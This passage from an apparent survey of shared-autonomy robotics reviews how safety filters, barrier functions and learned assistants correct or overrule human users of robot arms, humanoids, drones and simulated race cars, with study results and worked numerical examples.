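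Designers can partly choose which inputs the arm adapts to. If the training record lists the action that the policy proposed, the learner treats a person's change to that action as part of the environment and adapts to it. If the record lists the executed action, Q-learning ignores the change. Designers could therefore record the proposed action when a user accidentally tips the wrist and the executed action when a user presses the stop button. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* adds that a change can count as part of the environment only if it depends on nothing about the policy except its choice in the current state. Sally's changes do not meet this condition, because what she does above the flower bed depends on how she has seen the arm behave elsewhere.

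### Assistants that correct the user

Simulated users raise another problem, since the designer has to score the arm without knowing what its user will want. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, train an assistant only on requirements that hold whatever the goal. It observes the pilot's command a_h and adds a correction a_r, so the vehicle executes a_h + a_r. Training solves

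minimise E[‖a_r‖] subject to J(π_r) > d,

where J is the expected total of a general reward and d is a threshold. The general reward penalises crashing and leaving the area, and it favours slow, level flight. Keeping corrections small matters because an assistant could otherwise prevent every crash by cancelling the pilot's commands. Like other limits on an expected total, this one allows occasional failures.

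Training took 100 million time steps, far too many for human pilots, so Schaff and Walter used simulated ones. A *laggy* pilot repeated its last action 80% of the time, and a *noisy* pilot acted at random half the time. *Imitation* pilots were neural networks trained to copy novices, including their mistakes. The researchers trained a separate assistant with each kind of pilot, then tested every pairing of assistant and pilot for 1,000 episodes. The Lunar Lander results below give the share of successful landings, then the share of crashes.

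| Assistant trained with | Laggy pilot | Noisy pilot | Imitation pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 38.9% / 56.7% | 19.9% / 79.4% | 0.3% / 99.6% |
| Laggy pilot | 55.2% / 39.7% | 49.3% / 49.5% | 0.9% / 98.8% |
| Noisy pilot | 82.8% / 7.3% | 86.6% / 3.6% | 14.7% / 48.1% |
| Imitation pilot | 62.4% / 29.3% | 60.2% / 16.1% | 0.3% / 1.5% |

The assistant trained with the noisy pilot worked best for both the noisy and laggy pilots. It helped the laggy pilot even more than the assistant trained with that pilot did, perhaps because noise produces more varied situations. But the imitation pilot still crashed in nearly half of all episodes with this assistant. Only the assistant trained with imitation pilots prevented that, and initial attempts to train with all three kinds of pilot brought little improvement.

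The assistant trained with imitation pilots almost eliminated their crashes but didn't help them land. In a task where a simulated drone had to reach a floating target, one assistant cut the laggy pilot's crash rate from 23.4% to 0.8%, but it steadied the drone so strongly that the success rate fell from 67.6% to 6.0%.

Human pilots did much better with the assistant. Schaff and Walter tested the version trained with imitation pilots on 16 people in the lunar tasks and 16 in the drone task, against a placebo that added nothing. With the assistant, people landed successfully 90% of the time on average. It also helped them fly to arbitrary points on the screen, which it hadn't been trained to do. In the drone task, 11 of the 16 had significantly fewer crashes and 7 had significantly more successes. However, the assistant commonly overrode pilots' commands in order to steady the drone, so they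 ran out of time more often.

For Sally, the general requirements would have to be the constraints that no user may remove. If the assistant were also trained to prevent spills, it would turn her wrist command back towards level.

Sha and colleagues applied this approach to a real robot arm. People steered it remotely to mesh gears, thread a nut and insert a peg, while the assistant made small corrections. Unlike Schaff and Walter, they also rewarded the assistant for completing the particular task, so its training depended on the goal. Their simulated user needed less than five minutes of recorded control. It looks up recorded commands close to the current one, picks one and replays the short sequence that followed.

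In simulation, progress through each task was scored from 0 to 1. When helping the simulated user it had trained with, the assistant raised progress in nut threading from 0.16 to 0.81. When the user was instead a neural network trained to imitate the same kind of data, the assistant raised progress only from 0.03 to 0.21. It slightly hindered a skilled simulated pilot inserting a peg, lowering progress from 0.99 to 0.93. An assistant trained with the neural-network user reduced that pilot's progress to 0.44, so a poor model of the user can make assistance much worse than none.

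In the trial with 16 people, the assistant improved success at nut threading by up to 30%, but only four people, all experienced, did that task. Sha and colleagues acknowledge that they assume users behave the same with help as without it. People may well start to rely on the corrections or work against them. Neither study tested a pilot who was trying to cause damage.

### Training with the safety filter

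A safety filter also changes the policy's actions, and a policy trained without the filter may respond badly to it. Suppose a filter limits the arm to 0.25 metres per second near a person. Whether the policy outputs 0.3 or 0.9, the arm moves at 0.25 and the reward is the same, so the reward doesn't train the policy to choose the lower speed. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

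Researchers have compared two ways of including a safety filter in training. The learner can treat the filter as part of the environment, proposing an action and observing the result. It can also treat the filter as the last layer of the policy and calculate how changing the proposed action would change the filtered one. Under mild assumptions, both approaches have the same optimal value. But aliasing, where the filter turns different proposed actions into the same action, does more damage in the second approach, because the calculation shows that proposing a slightly smaller action would leave the filtered action unchanged.

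When the filter is part of the environment, a common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the correction. In the example, the filter corrects the request for 0.3 by 0.05 and the request for 0.9 by 0.65, so the policy learns to request smaller actions. Markgraf and colleagues propose a similar penalty for the version with the filter inside the policy, which can then match or outperform the version with the filter in the environment. In shared control, the penalty should count only corrections to the policy's own commands. Otherwise the policy would be penalised whenever the arm's user pushed towards a limit, which would give it another incentive to avoid her.

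A filter and a penalty can also work well together when only the penalty is used in training. *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* tests this on a simulated Digit humanoid that has to keep its feet at least 8 cm apart sideways while being pushed repeatedly. During training, a simplified model of walking predicts the outcome of each step, and the reward falls if that outcome breaks the safety condition. After training, a filter can use the same model to move an unsafe foothold to the nearest allowed one. To score each policy, the researchers added up how far the feet came inside the limit and divided the total by that of the worst policy.

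| | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| Training with the safety penalty | 0.13 | 0 |

The filter alone left some violations because the robot's lower-level controller didn't place the feet exactly as instructed. The penalty made the policy choose wider steps, which left room for such errors. The combination also made the robot sway more sideways and take longer to settle. All four figures come from a single simulated trial, so the zero violations are encouraging but not a guarantee.

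*Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) starts from policies that already work. The humanoids follow a reference motion, which may come from a remote operator, while a filter keeps the body away from obstacles. Without further training, the policy and the filter can work against each other. If the reference motion reaches into an obstacle, the filter holds the hand back, the policy pushes it forward again to reduce the tracking error, and the robot starts to shake. A penalty for being corrected contains no information about where the obstacle is, so the policy can't adjust before the filter intervenes.

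Their method, *CoFiT*, continues training with the filter on. The policy receives a description of the nearest constraint, including how close the robot is, how fast it is approaching and which changes in action would help. It also receives a history of the filter's corrections, and training penalizes it for needing them. The researchers applied CoFiT to two trackers, TWIST2 and SONIC, and removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The filter was on in every test.

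| Further training | TWIST2: time in violation | TWIST2: tracking error | SONIC: time in violation | SONIC: tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoFiT | 1.71% | 4.33 cm | 11.27% | 13.07 cm |
| Filter and constraint information | 5.01% | 3.54 cm | 12.40% | 12.53 cm |
| Filter and penalties | 15.48% | 5.45 cm | 13.38% | 13.57 cm |
| Filter only | 19.31% | 3.77 cm | 14.20% | 12.63 cm |
| No filter | 23.75% | 4.08 cm | 20.45% | 7.11 cm |

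Information about the constraint helped more than penalties did, especially for TWIST2. Training TWIST2 with the filter alone helped surprisingly little. For SONIC, every version trained with the filter followed the reference much less accurately, so the user would get a safer robot that follows commands less closely.

Mohnot and colleagues then had a real Unitree G1 humanoid reach towards a basketball while following a reference that led into the forbidden space around the ball. With the TWIST2 tracker trained without the filter, operators stopped five of ten trials because the robot thrashed violently. With CoFiT, they stopped none, and time in violation fell from 46.9% to 8.1%. Operators stopped no SONIC trials with either training method, and its violations fell from 7.6% to 5.2% with CoFiT. These trials didn't include a policy trained with the filter alone, so they can't show how much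 the constraint information and penalties contributed on the real robot.

The reference in these trials was also fixed in advance, but a person would react when the robot held back. Sally's arm would have to cope with both her hand and the filter. The results suggest giving its policy her current wrist command and a description of the nearest limit, and training it with users who respond to what the arm does.

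## What can a safety filter guarantee when the user holds some controls?

Training can make a policy less likely to hurt someone, but it doesn't guarantee safety at any particular moment. A safety filter is meant to guarantee that a robot that starts in a safe state will never enter the failure set. The strength of that guarantee depends on which controls the filter can change. For example, it may be able to redirect Sally's arm but not her hand on the wrist.

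### From a margin to a safe set

Filters start from a margin function g(x), which is negative when the state x is a failure. For a robot driving towards a wall, g can be the distance to the wall. But the margin only describes the present, so a robot one metre from a wall has a margin of 1 whether it is parked or moving at 20 metres per second.

The *safety value* looks ahead:

V(x) = min{ g(x), maxₐ V(f(x, a)) }.

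The value V(x) of a state x is the smaller of its current margin and the best value the robot can reach at the next step. V(x) is therefore the smallest margin the robot would have from x onward if it did its best to avoid failure. It measures safety rather than expected reward. The safe set contains every state with V(x) ≥ 0, and from each of these states at least one action keeps the robot in the set.

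The maximum assumes that one controller chooses the whole action. In partitioned control, the robot chooses only r, and the user chooses u. To be sure of avoiding failure, the designer has to assume that the user may do the worst thing possible:

V(x) = min{ g(x), maxᵣ minᵤ V(f(x, (u, r))) }.

Giving u to an opponent can only lower the value, so the safe set shrinks or at best stays the same.

The order of the maximum and minimum also matters. In the order written, the robot must choose r before it receives u. If the filter reads the user's command first, the order becomes minᵤ maxᵣ, and the value is at least as high. Suppose somebody's hand is under a cup of tea, and Sally may tip the cup to the left or the right. The tea misses the hand if the arm moves the cup in the direction it tips. The arm can always choose the correct direction if it reads her command first, but otherwise it has to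 guess.

### One robot, several stopping distances

A robot moves towards a wall at 6 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 6 m/s². The user controls the throttle. The distance the robot needs is

v² / (2 × net deceleration),

where v is its speed and the net deceleration is what remains of the braking after the user's throttle has worked against it.

| Who controls the throttle | Net deceleration | Distance needed |
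|---|---|---|
| The filter can cut it | 6 m/s² | 3 m |
| The user can keep adding 3 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 6 m |
| The user can keep adding 6 m/s² | 0 | No distance is enough |
| Equal blend of the user's +3 and the robot's −6 | 1.5 m/s² | 12 m |

At 4 metres from the wall, the safety value is 4 − 3 = 1 if the filter can cut the throttle and 4 − 6 = −2 if the user can keep adding 3 m/s². So the same robot at the same distance and speed is safe in the first case and unsafe in the second. The last row shows that a fixed blend can be even worse, because it weakens the braking as well as the throttle.

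The first three rows assume that the two commands add up, and the whole table assumes that the brakes reach full strength instantly and that the filter reacts without delay. If the filter instead takes 0.2 seconds to cut the throttle while the user adds 3 m/s², the robot travels 1.26 metres in that time and speeds up to 6.6 m/s. It then needs another 3.63 metres to stop, so the total stopping distance is about 4.9 metres instead of 3.

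The same reasoning applies to hot tea. Suppose the tea spills when the cup tilts by 45 degrees, and Sally can turn the wrist at up to 90 degrees per second. If the cup starts level, the arm has half a second to get clear of anyone underneath. At 0.25 metres per second, it can move 12.5 cm in that time. The arm may therefore carry the cup over a person only where it can get clear of them by moving 12.5 cm or less. This limit applies even if Sally doesn't intend to touch the wrist.

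Designers can enlarge this safe set without guessing what the user intends, by using hardware that limits the worst she can do. If the wrist motor can't turn faster than 45 degrees per second, the arm has a full second to move and can cover 25 cm.

### Switching at the edge or slowing down before it

The simplest filter, called *last-resort*, executes the proposed action while V(x) is above 0. When V(x) reaches 0, the filter switches to a fallback, the action that leads to the highest value at the next step. The robot whose throttle the filter can cut would drive at 6 metres per second until the wall is 3 metres away and then brake as hard as possible.

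Waiting until the last moment to switch to the fallback interferes with the user as little as possible, but it leaves no margin for error. The racing software in *Safety with Agency* ran its filter loop 30 times a second, and at that rate a robot moving at 6 metres per second travels 20 cm between checks. In practice, a last-resort filter therefore has to switch somewhat early. Its fallback also ignores what the user was trying to do.

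The other main type uses a *control barrier function*, h, which is non-negative on a safe region and limits how fast the robot may approach its edge. At each step, the robot may use up at most a fraction κ of what remains:

h(f(x, a)) − h(x) ≥ −κ · h(x), with κ above 0 and at most 1.

The filter looks for the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies this inequality:

minimise ‖a − a_proposed‖² subject to h(f(x, a)) ≥ (1 − κ) · h(x).

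If the proposed action already satisfies it, the filter changes nothing.

Suppose the user commands the robot's speed directly, the filter checks it ten times a second, h is the distance to the wall in metres, and κ is 0.1. The robot may then cover at most a tenth of the remaining distance in each tenth of a second, so its speed in metres per second can't exceed its distance from the wall in metres. At 2 metres from the wall, a user who asks for 3 metres per second gets 2, while one who asks for 1 gets 1. The limit falls as the robot approaches the wall, so the robot never quite reaches the wall.

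But h is a control barrier function only if every state in the safe region has an available action that satisfies the inequality. Staying within this speed limit while slowing from 6 metres per second takes 6 m/s² of braking, the most the robot has. At 8 metres per second it would take 8 m/s², so distance alone is not a valid h at that speed. If the user can keep adding 3 m/s² of acceleration, only 3 m/s² of braking remain, and the rule holds only up to 3 metres per second. A function that passed tests on an autonomous robot may therefore fail once a user controls the throttle.

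One solution is to use the safety value itself as h. By the equation that defines V, the robot always has an action that keeps the value from falling, provided that the calculation of V included the user's control. *Safety with Agency* takes this route, though without a worst-case user, because its filter can change everything the driver does. Its software learned Q(x, a), the safety value of taking action a in state x, by practising in a racing simulator. The filter then picks the action closest to the driver's that satisfies

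Q(x, a) ≥ γ · V(x),

where γ plays the role of 1 − κ. It needs no formula for how the car moves, because Q already reflects where each action leads.

The researchers gave one group of drivers this barrier filter and another group a last-resort filter based on the same learned values. The barrier filter intervened more often, during 30.3% of the driving time compared with 19.7%, but its corrections were smaller. It changed the driver's input by 0.184 on average, compared with 0.305 for the last-resort filter, on controls that range from −1 to 1. Crash rates did not differ significantly between the two filters. These figures do not measure how drivers felt about the corrections.

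### Which command does the filter check?

A filter can check the user's command before it reaches the policy, the policy's output, or the combined command just before the motors. Its position determines which parts of the action it can change, and so which safe set applies. If it can change only r, it must keep the robot safe under the worst possible u. If it can change the whole action, the larger safe set applies, but Sally no longer really controls the wrist.

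*Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (Morton, Mohnot and Pavone, 2026) compared filters at two of these points. As in the CoFiT tests, the TWIST2 and SONIC policies make a humanoid follow a reference motion, which software derives from a person's movements. In simulation, the robot's arms collided immediately when an operator commanded it to cross them. The robot could still hit itself after the researchers corrected the reference to keep the arms apart, because the policy aims for the reference and may overshoot it.

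To measure this, they ran 100 trials of each filter on two tasks, with movements at half to twice normal speed and without retraining the policies. One task was the arm crossing, and the other was a karate chop towards a table whose surface the hand was not allowed to cross. The results table gives the percentage of frames in which the robot broke the constraint.

| Filter on | Arm crossing, TWIST2 | Arm crossing, SONIC | Chop, TWIST2 | Chop, SONIC |
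|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.6 | 37.7 | 20.6 | 18.9 |
| Reference | 8.5 | 7.5 | 12.6 | 7.6 |
| Policy's output | 0.35 | 1.24 | 0.28 | 3.10 |
| Both | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Filtering the user's input to the policy removes many violations but leaves deep ones. In the chop, TWIST2's hand still went about 10 cm past the limit on average at its deepest, but less than a tenth of a millimetre when the filter checked the output. In the first row, both policies broke the self-collision constraint in more than a third of frames, even though engineers know about self-collision when they train a policy and often penalise it in the reward.

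On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, the output filter alone let the hand go slightly past the limit during fast movements because its model of the robot wasn't exact. Morton and colleagues therefore recommend filtering both the reference and the output. They also warn that correcting the output may put the policy in states outside its training distribution, whereas correcting the reference generally doesn't. The output filter can therefore cause the same problem as Sally's hand.

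Correcting the policy's input has another weakness when the correction takes time. In *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026), a user steers a four-legged robot, a simple planner turns the steering into footholds, and a learned policy walks to them. The filter simulates the next five footsteps and, if it predicts a collision, searches for other footholds near the planned ones.

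Shirwatkar and colleagues increased the number of search rounds from three to six for one of the search methods. The plans improved, and the number of planning steps with a predicted violation fell from 9.1 to 6.5. But the robot touched obstacles in 45.8 time steps instead of 28.6. The longer search took 0.64 seconds instead of 0.26, so the robot was following an outdated plan. Most of the remaining contacts came from legs swinging between footholds and from extra steps that the policy added, so safe footholds evidently don't ensure a safe walk. The researchers claim no theoretical guarantee.

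#### Filtering after the blend

Blending the user's command with the policy's can produce an unsafe motion even when each command is safe on its own. Suppose a post stands in front of the gripper, and the user steers 20 cm to the left of it while the policy steers 20 cm to the right. Both paths are safe, but an equal blend drives the gripper into the post. A filter that checked each command separately would approve both and miss the collision.

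Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, therefore place the filter after the blend. The blend produces a target pose for the gripper, and *inverse kinematics* is the calculation that finds joint angles θ to reach such a pose. BarrierIK adds a safety condition to that calculation. For each obstacle, h is the smallest gap between the arm and the obstacle, minus a safety margin. The change in joint angles, Δθ, must satisfy

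∇h(θ) · Δθ ≥ −(c₁h + c₂h³),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The left side estimates how much the movement will change the gap. The right side is the loss it permits, which shrinks to nothing as h approaches 0. If the arm is already too close, h is negative and the right side becomes positive, so the arm has to move away.

The researchers ran 40 simulations each of BarrierIK, a version that only penalised closeness to obstacles, and a version that ignored obstacles. In one task, the gripper moved through a shelf-like frame on a path that deliberately cut slightly into the edges. The average number of contacts was 44.1 without obstacle avoidance, 19.3 with the penalty and 16.8 with BarrierIK. With moving obstacles, the average was 13.4 without avoidance, 1.6 with the penalty and 2.1 with BarrierIK.

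BarrierIK is designed to prevent contact, but some contacts still happened, though they were shorter and shallower than with the penalty. Small violations occur because the arm moves in steps and the calculation uses straight lines to approximate the curved relation between joint positions and distances. The filter also doesn't estimate how fast obstacles are moving. The arm moved less smoothly than with the penalty, especially among the moving obstacles.

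Ten people then used the system in virtual reality to put three cubes in a basket among clutter. Blended assistance without the barrier led to more collisions than no assistance. Applying the barrier after the blend led to fewer collisions than the other blended versions. Collisions were lowest when people had the barrier and no assistance. Guler and colleagues make no claims about statistical significance because the group was small. Still, the pattern suggests that a designer who mainly wants fewer collisions should ask whether the blend is needed before adding a filter to correct it.

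### What the filter assumes about the user

Any prediction about a shared robot depends on an assumption about what the person will do next. Depending on the filter, the assumption is that the person will do the worst thing possible, keep doing what they are doing, or do what people usually do.

In *A Barrier Pair Method for Safe Human-Robot Shared Autonomy*, He, Ghasemi and colleagues (2021) calculate regions of states for a robot arm, together with controllers that keep the arm inside those regions when a person pushes on its end with any force up to a fixed limit. Neighbouring regions overlap, so the arm can pass from one to the next until it reaches a target. They demonstrated this on a simulated two-link arm, with an operator applying the force through a keyboard.

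The filter can guarantee safety only if the user's input stays within the fixed limit the designer assumed. If the designer assumes that the user can accelerate the robot by at most 3 m/s², the filter keeps 6 metres free in front of the wall. A user who accelerates it by 4 m/s² leaves only 2 m/s² of braking, and the robot then needs 9 metres to stop.

The method also infers which target the person wants and constrains the arm to reach that target without passing through any of the others. If the inference is wrong, the method will treat the right target as a forbidden region, and its protection against strong pushes won't prevent this.

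Worst-case assumptions can also make the task impossible. *Safety with Agency* did not model the opposing driver as an adversary, because an adversary could swerve into the car at any time and overtaking would never count as safe. The researchers accept that they therefore can't guarantee against collisions. The arm trained against an adversary delivered nothing, and a robot designed for the worst its user could do may likewise refuse to carry tea past anyone.

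In *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control*, Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019) describe a filter that doesn't try to guess the user's goal. At every step, it predicts what would happen if each of about 10,000 possible inputs continued almost unchanged for a short period. It discards the inputs that lead to a safety violation and executes the remaining one closest to the user's. Because the filter can change the entire input, a user can't force a harmful command through as long as the predictions are right and a safe alternative exists.

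The assumption of constant input makes the filter reject some safe commands. Suppose the robot is 3 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 2 metres per second. The user wants to accelerate at 3 m/s² for 0.2 seconds, then brake fully at 6 m/s². The robot would stop after about 1 metre, with 2 metres to spare. But a filter that looks one second ahead predicts the robot's path as if the acceleration lasted the full second. That would carry the robot 3.5 metres, into the wall, so the filter rejects the command. Broad and colleagues acknowledge this problem and think it may bother users less because the filter recalculates at every step, but they did not test that.

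If the look-ahead is too short, the filter makes the opposite error and intervenes too late. With half a second of prediction, a robot coasting at 12 metres per second passes the check until it is 6 metres from the wall, although it needs 12 metres to stop. The look-ahead therefore has to be long enough for the slowest recovery. Broad and colleagues chose theirs by watching how each system responded to random inputs.

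A third approach learns from data how people behave. Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016), in *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*, use the example of a wheelchair that has to cross a room without hitting a robotic vacuum cleaner. They record people doing the task and estimate the probability of each command in each state. Software then calculates a strategy for the machine such that the blend of both,

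b(s) · user's probabilities + (1 − b(s)) · machine's probabilities,

keeps the chance of a collision below a set limit. The weight b(s) can be lower in dangerous places.

The guarantee holds only if the user behaves like the people in the data. Suppose users steer into the cleaner's path with probability 0.2 at a certain spot, the machine never does, b is 0.5, and half of such moves end in a collision. The risk is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5%, which a designer might accept. For a user who always steers that way, the risk is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 25%. Lowering b to 0.1 at that spot would bring this user's risk back to 5%, but the guarantee would then hold for any user only because users would have almost no control there.

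People may also change their behaviour because the filter is there. Broad and colleagues tested their filter with 20 people, who drove a simulated race car and a two-wheeled balancing robot with and without it. The filter significantly increased the share of runs that stayed safe, but participants were much less cautious when it was on. They deliberately drove at the edge of safety and even acted as adversaries to test the filter. A model learned from cautious people would have predicted these users' behaviour poorly, which counts against relying on a learned model where the harm is serious.

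Designers can make different assumptions about the user for different hazards. When the robot holds hot tea above someone's lap, the filter can guard against the fastest turn of the wrist that the motor permits. When the robot might spill water beside a flowerpot, a model of typical users is enough, because a wrong prediction does little harm.

### Where the guarantee ends

All these guarantees apply only to the safe set that someone has specified. If the margin g includes the wall and the table but not people's faces, an arm that a user pushes towards a bystander's face will have an ample margin until contact. The same happens if g includes faces but the camera doesn't detect the bystander's. Morton and colleagues assume that the positions and shapes of obstacles are known, as do Shirwatkar and colleagues. In a home, sensors have to supply this information, and the filter will act on any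 errors in it.

Even with perfect sensing, the conditions can conflict. Suppose a robot must keep its hand 50 cm from each of two people who stand 80 cm apart, and its hand is between them. No position satisfies both rules, so the optimisation has no solution. Many filters then allow a shortfall t for each constraint, which must be at least 0, and add a penalty for it:

minimise ‖a − a_proposed‖² + ρ₁t₁ + ρ₂t₂.

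If the weights ρ₁ and ρ₂ are equal, staying 40 cm from both people incurs the same penalty as staying 50 cm from one and 30 cm from the other, since the shortfalls add up to 20 cm either way. The robot will usually do something sensible, but its safety is no longer guaranteed. Morton and colleagues say this about their own filters, and add that checking only at intervals, limits on motor strength and errors in the robot's model also weaken the theoretical guarantees in practice.

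A barrier function also constrains the robot only one time step at a time. When a humanoid walks towards a bar at head height, it can avoid the bar by leaning back or by crouching. Both satisfy the constraint at first, but leaning back makes the robot unstable. Morton and colleagues leave this choice to the remote operator, so safety depends partly on the user choosing correctly. In another example, an obstacle approaches a robot that is standing still. The filter treats both feet as fixed to the floor, so it can't find a way to avoid a collision, even though stepping to the side would work. They therefore add a second barrier function, based on a simplified model of walking. When an obstacle comes too close, this function sends a safe walking velocity to the software that plans the leg movements. They describe this as safe in most cases but not as a firm guarantee.

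The safety value V could in principle account for these longer consequences, but exact calculation becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, according to *Safety with Agency*. The race car's filter receives 133 numbers, so its designers trained a neural network for more than three weeks to approximate the value. If the true value of a state is −0.3 and the network returns 0.2, a last-resort filter does nothing, even though avoiding a crash is no longer guaranteed. The network is most likely to be wrong in situations that were rare in training, and a user can steer the car into them. The designers tried to reduce this problem by starting much of the training from dangerous situations. Drivers with the filter had almost no failures, which is good evidence that it works for that car on that track, but not proof.

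Improving the filter's calculation would not show what the user is trying to achieve. The filter measures how far its correction departs from the user's command, so it treats every command within the constraints as equally worth carrying out. Without a rule against spilling, it lets Sally pour water over a laptop, whether the laptop is hers or someone else's. Sally can use the permission switch m to indicate whether she means to pour, but a sensor that measures the cup's position and tilt can't detect whether she is entitled to.

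## When should the robot overrule the user?

Whether a robot should block a command depends on why the command conflicts with its rules. The user may be about to cause harm without knowing it, as when she pushes the robot's arm forward without noticing a face behind the cup it is holding. She may have information the robot lacks, such as that the laptop on the table is broken and she uses it as a tray. Or she may want something the reward function penalizes, such as pouring water on her flowers. The robot should overrule her in the first case and give way in the other two, but it may receive the same kind of command in all three.

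*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car. The car should defer to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

A simple calculation shows how sure the robot needs to be. Let q be the probability that the command would cause harm, H the size of that harm, and C the cost to the user of a needless refusal. Allowing the command has an expected cost of qH and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − q)C, so blocking is better when

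q > C / (C + H).

If a blow to the face counts as 1,000 and a needless stop as 5, the arm should block the command once q, the probability of harm, exceeds 0.5%. If a puddle on the table and a spoiled watering both count as 5, q has to exceed 50%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the two hazards need different thresholds. Estimating q is harder than setting the threshold, and designers disagree about whether to expect mistakes from the person or the machine.

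### A filter for 83 racing drivers

*Safety with Agency* studies a setting where the person often makes the mistake. Eighty-three unpaid volunteers, recruited at the researchers' university, used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a simulated car around the Silverstone circuit, with one slower car to overtake. Most could drive but had never raced.

The researchers divided the participants into three groups with similar driving experience. One group of 29 had the barrier filter, also called the smooth filter. Another 29 had the last-resort filter, with an emergency policy as its fallback, and the remaining 25 had no filter. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes in their group's condition, and five more without help. Before the middle session, the researchers told all of them that they might receive AI assistance, so that any effect of expecting help would be present in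 every group.

The smooth filter tested 2,000 commands on the line between the driver's command and the emergency policy's, and chose the safe one nearest to the driver's. For example, if the driver wasn't braking and the emergency policy would brake fully, the car braked at 30% when that was enough. The researchers also tried searching all possible commands, but the safety results were unsatisfactory because the learned estimate of safety contained errors. Restricting the search to the line helped compensate for those errors.

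Drivers with the smooth filter had almost no failures and left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers. They also had fewer collisions, but that difference was not significant. The researchers suspect that the comparison understates the risk of unassisted driving, because people often overtook in unsuitable places, got past the other car and then ran off the track.

After each session, participants rated their experience on five-point scales. The table compares ratings of the middle session.

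| Rating | Smooth filter compared with no filter | Smooth filter compared with last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in driving safely | Higher | No significant difference |
| Agency (control over the car) | No significant difference | Higher |
| Comfort (smoothness of the drive) | No significant difference | Higher |
| Satisfaction | Higher | Higher |

The researchers conclude that the smooth filter doesn't compromise agency or comfort. That is a little too strong, since unassisted drivers gave the highest average ratings for both, and groups of 25 to 29 people may be too small to reveal a modest loss. The smooth filter's advantage over the last-resort filter is better supported, because people using the last-resort filter gave lower ratings for agency and comfort in the second session than in the first.

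Participants also rated the last-resort filter as less predictable than no filter. This is weak evidence of automation surprise because the two statements used to measure predictability had a consistency score of only 0.175, and researchers usually want at least 0.70.

When the filters were turned off again for the final session, lap times got worse in both filter groups but kept improving in the unassisted group. These differences were not significant either, but drivers may have relied on the filter instead of learning the corners, which is a reason to test longer use.

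A simulator can't show how people respond to real danger. The seat didn't move, so the researchers asked whether the drive felt smooth, not whether it was physically comfortable. After a crash, the software put the car back on the track. People who risk nothing may attempt more dangerous manoeuvres and may also mind less when a machine takes over the brakes.

The study also leaves out the conflict that matters most to Sally, in which the user is avoiding a harm that the filter ignores. The filter was designed to keep the car on the track, and presumably every driver wanted that too. If a driver swerved onto the grass to avoid a person standing on the track, the filter would try to steer the car back, because its margin doesn't account for people. The results are good evidence about how to correct a driver's mistake, but they don't show how to tell whether the driver has made one.

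Guler and colleagues treat disagreements about the goal differently from collisions. Before their barrier checks the motion, the robot's share of the blend falls as its target moves away from the user's:

α = σ(p(d/s + b)),

where d is the distance between the targets, σ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1, and p, s and b are settings. With p = −4, s = 10 cm and b = −1, the robot's share is 98% when the targets coincide, 50% when they are 10 cm apart and 2% at 20 cm. The user therefore wins an argument about where to go, but the barrier can still change a motion that would hit something. The ten people in their virtual-reality trial also reported feeling safer and trusting the system more with the barrier.

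### Limiting how often the machine intervenes

Designers can also limit interventions directly. *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (Tan, Koleczek and colleagues, 2022) trains an assistant that receives the pilot's command and may replace it. The *penalty method* subtracts a fixed amount λ from the reward at every step in which the assistant replaces the command. The *budget method* allows a fixed number of replacements per episode. The assistant's state includes the number left, and once it reaches zero, the pilot's command always goes through. Training also penalises attempts to intervene after that point, so the assistant learns to save its interventions for when they matter.

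A third version adjusts λ during training, much as the Lagrangian method adjusts the weight on violations:

λ ← λ − η(c − I),

where c is the target intervention rate, I is 1 after an intervention and 0 otherwise, and η is the size of the adjustment. If c is 0.1 and η is 0.01, each intervention raises λ by 0.009 and each step without one lowers it by 0.001. The two balance when the assistant intervenes in one step out of ten.

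Tan and colleagues tested the methods with simulated pilots in Lunar Lander and Super Mario. They trained ten assistants for each setting and ran each for 100 episodes. The penalty method generally needed the fewest interventions for a given score. In Super Mario, it came close to the best possible score while replacing 21% of the commands. The budget method did very badly with a pilot that tended to repeat its last action, because that pilot's episodes were much longer and needed more corrections than the budget allowed.

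The version that adjusts λ intervened often even with target intervention rates of 0, 10% or 20%. Tan and colleagues compare a 10% target to a user's request not to lose control more than a tenth of the time. But the target is a soft constraint, and they acknowledge that the method can't serve someone who wants very few interventions.

They use the number of interventions as a stand-in for the user's experience, which they didn't measure with real people. This count treats a slight nudge of the wheel the same as a complete takeover, and the racing study casts doubt on it. The study's smooth filter intervened more often than the last-resort filter, yet drivers felt more in control with it because the corrections were smaller.

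A limit on interventions can also be dangerous when the harm is serious. If Sally's arm has 50 interventions and uses them all to keep the cup level, it has none left when she pushes it towards a face. Penalising each step of intervention can have a similar effect. If the penalty per step, λ, is 5, a ten-step correction incurs a penalty of 50. With a collision penalty of 100, the arm would intervene only if this cut the probability of a collision by more than 50 percentage points. Designers should therefore apply such limits only to matters that the user is entitled to decide, such as where to spill water.

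### Pushing back through the controls

A machine can object without overruling anyone. In *haptic* shared control, the user feels the objection as a force on the joystick or steering wheel. Zhang and Tron (2026), in *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, use a handheld stylus to fly a drone. A filter calculates a safe command, and the stylus pushes with a force

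F = k(u_safe − u_user),

but the drone still executes u_user. Someone who keeps pushing can fly it into a wall.

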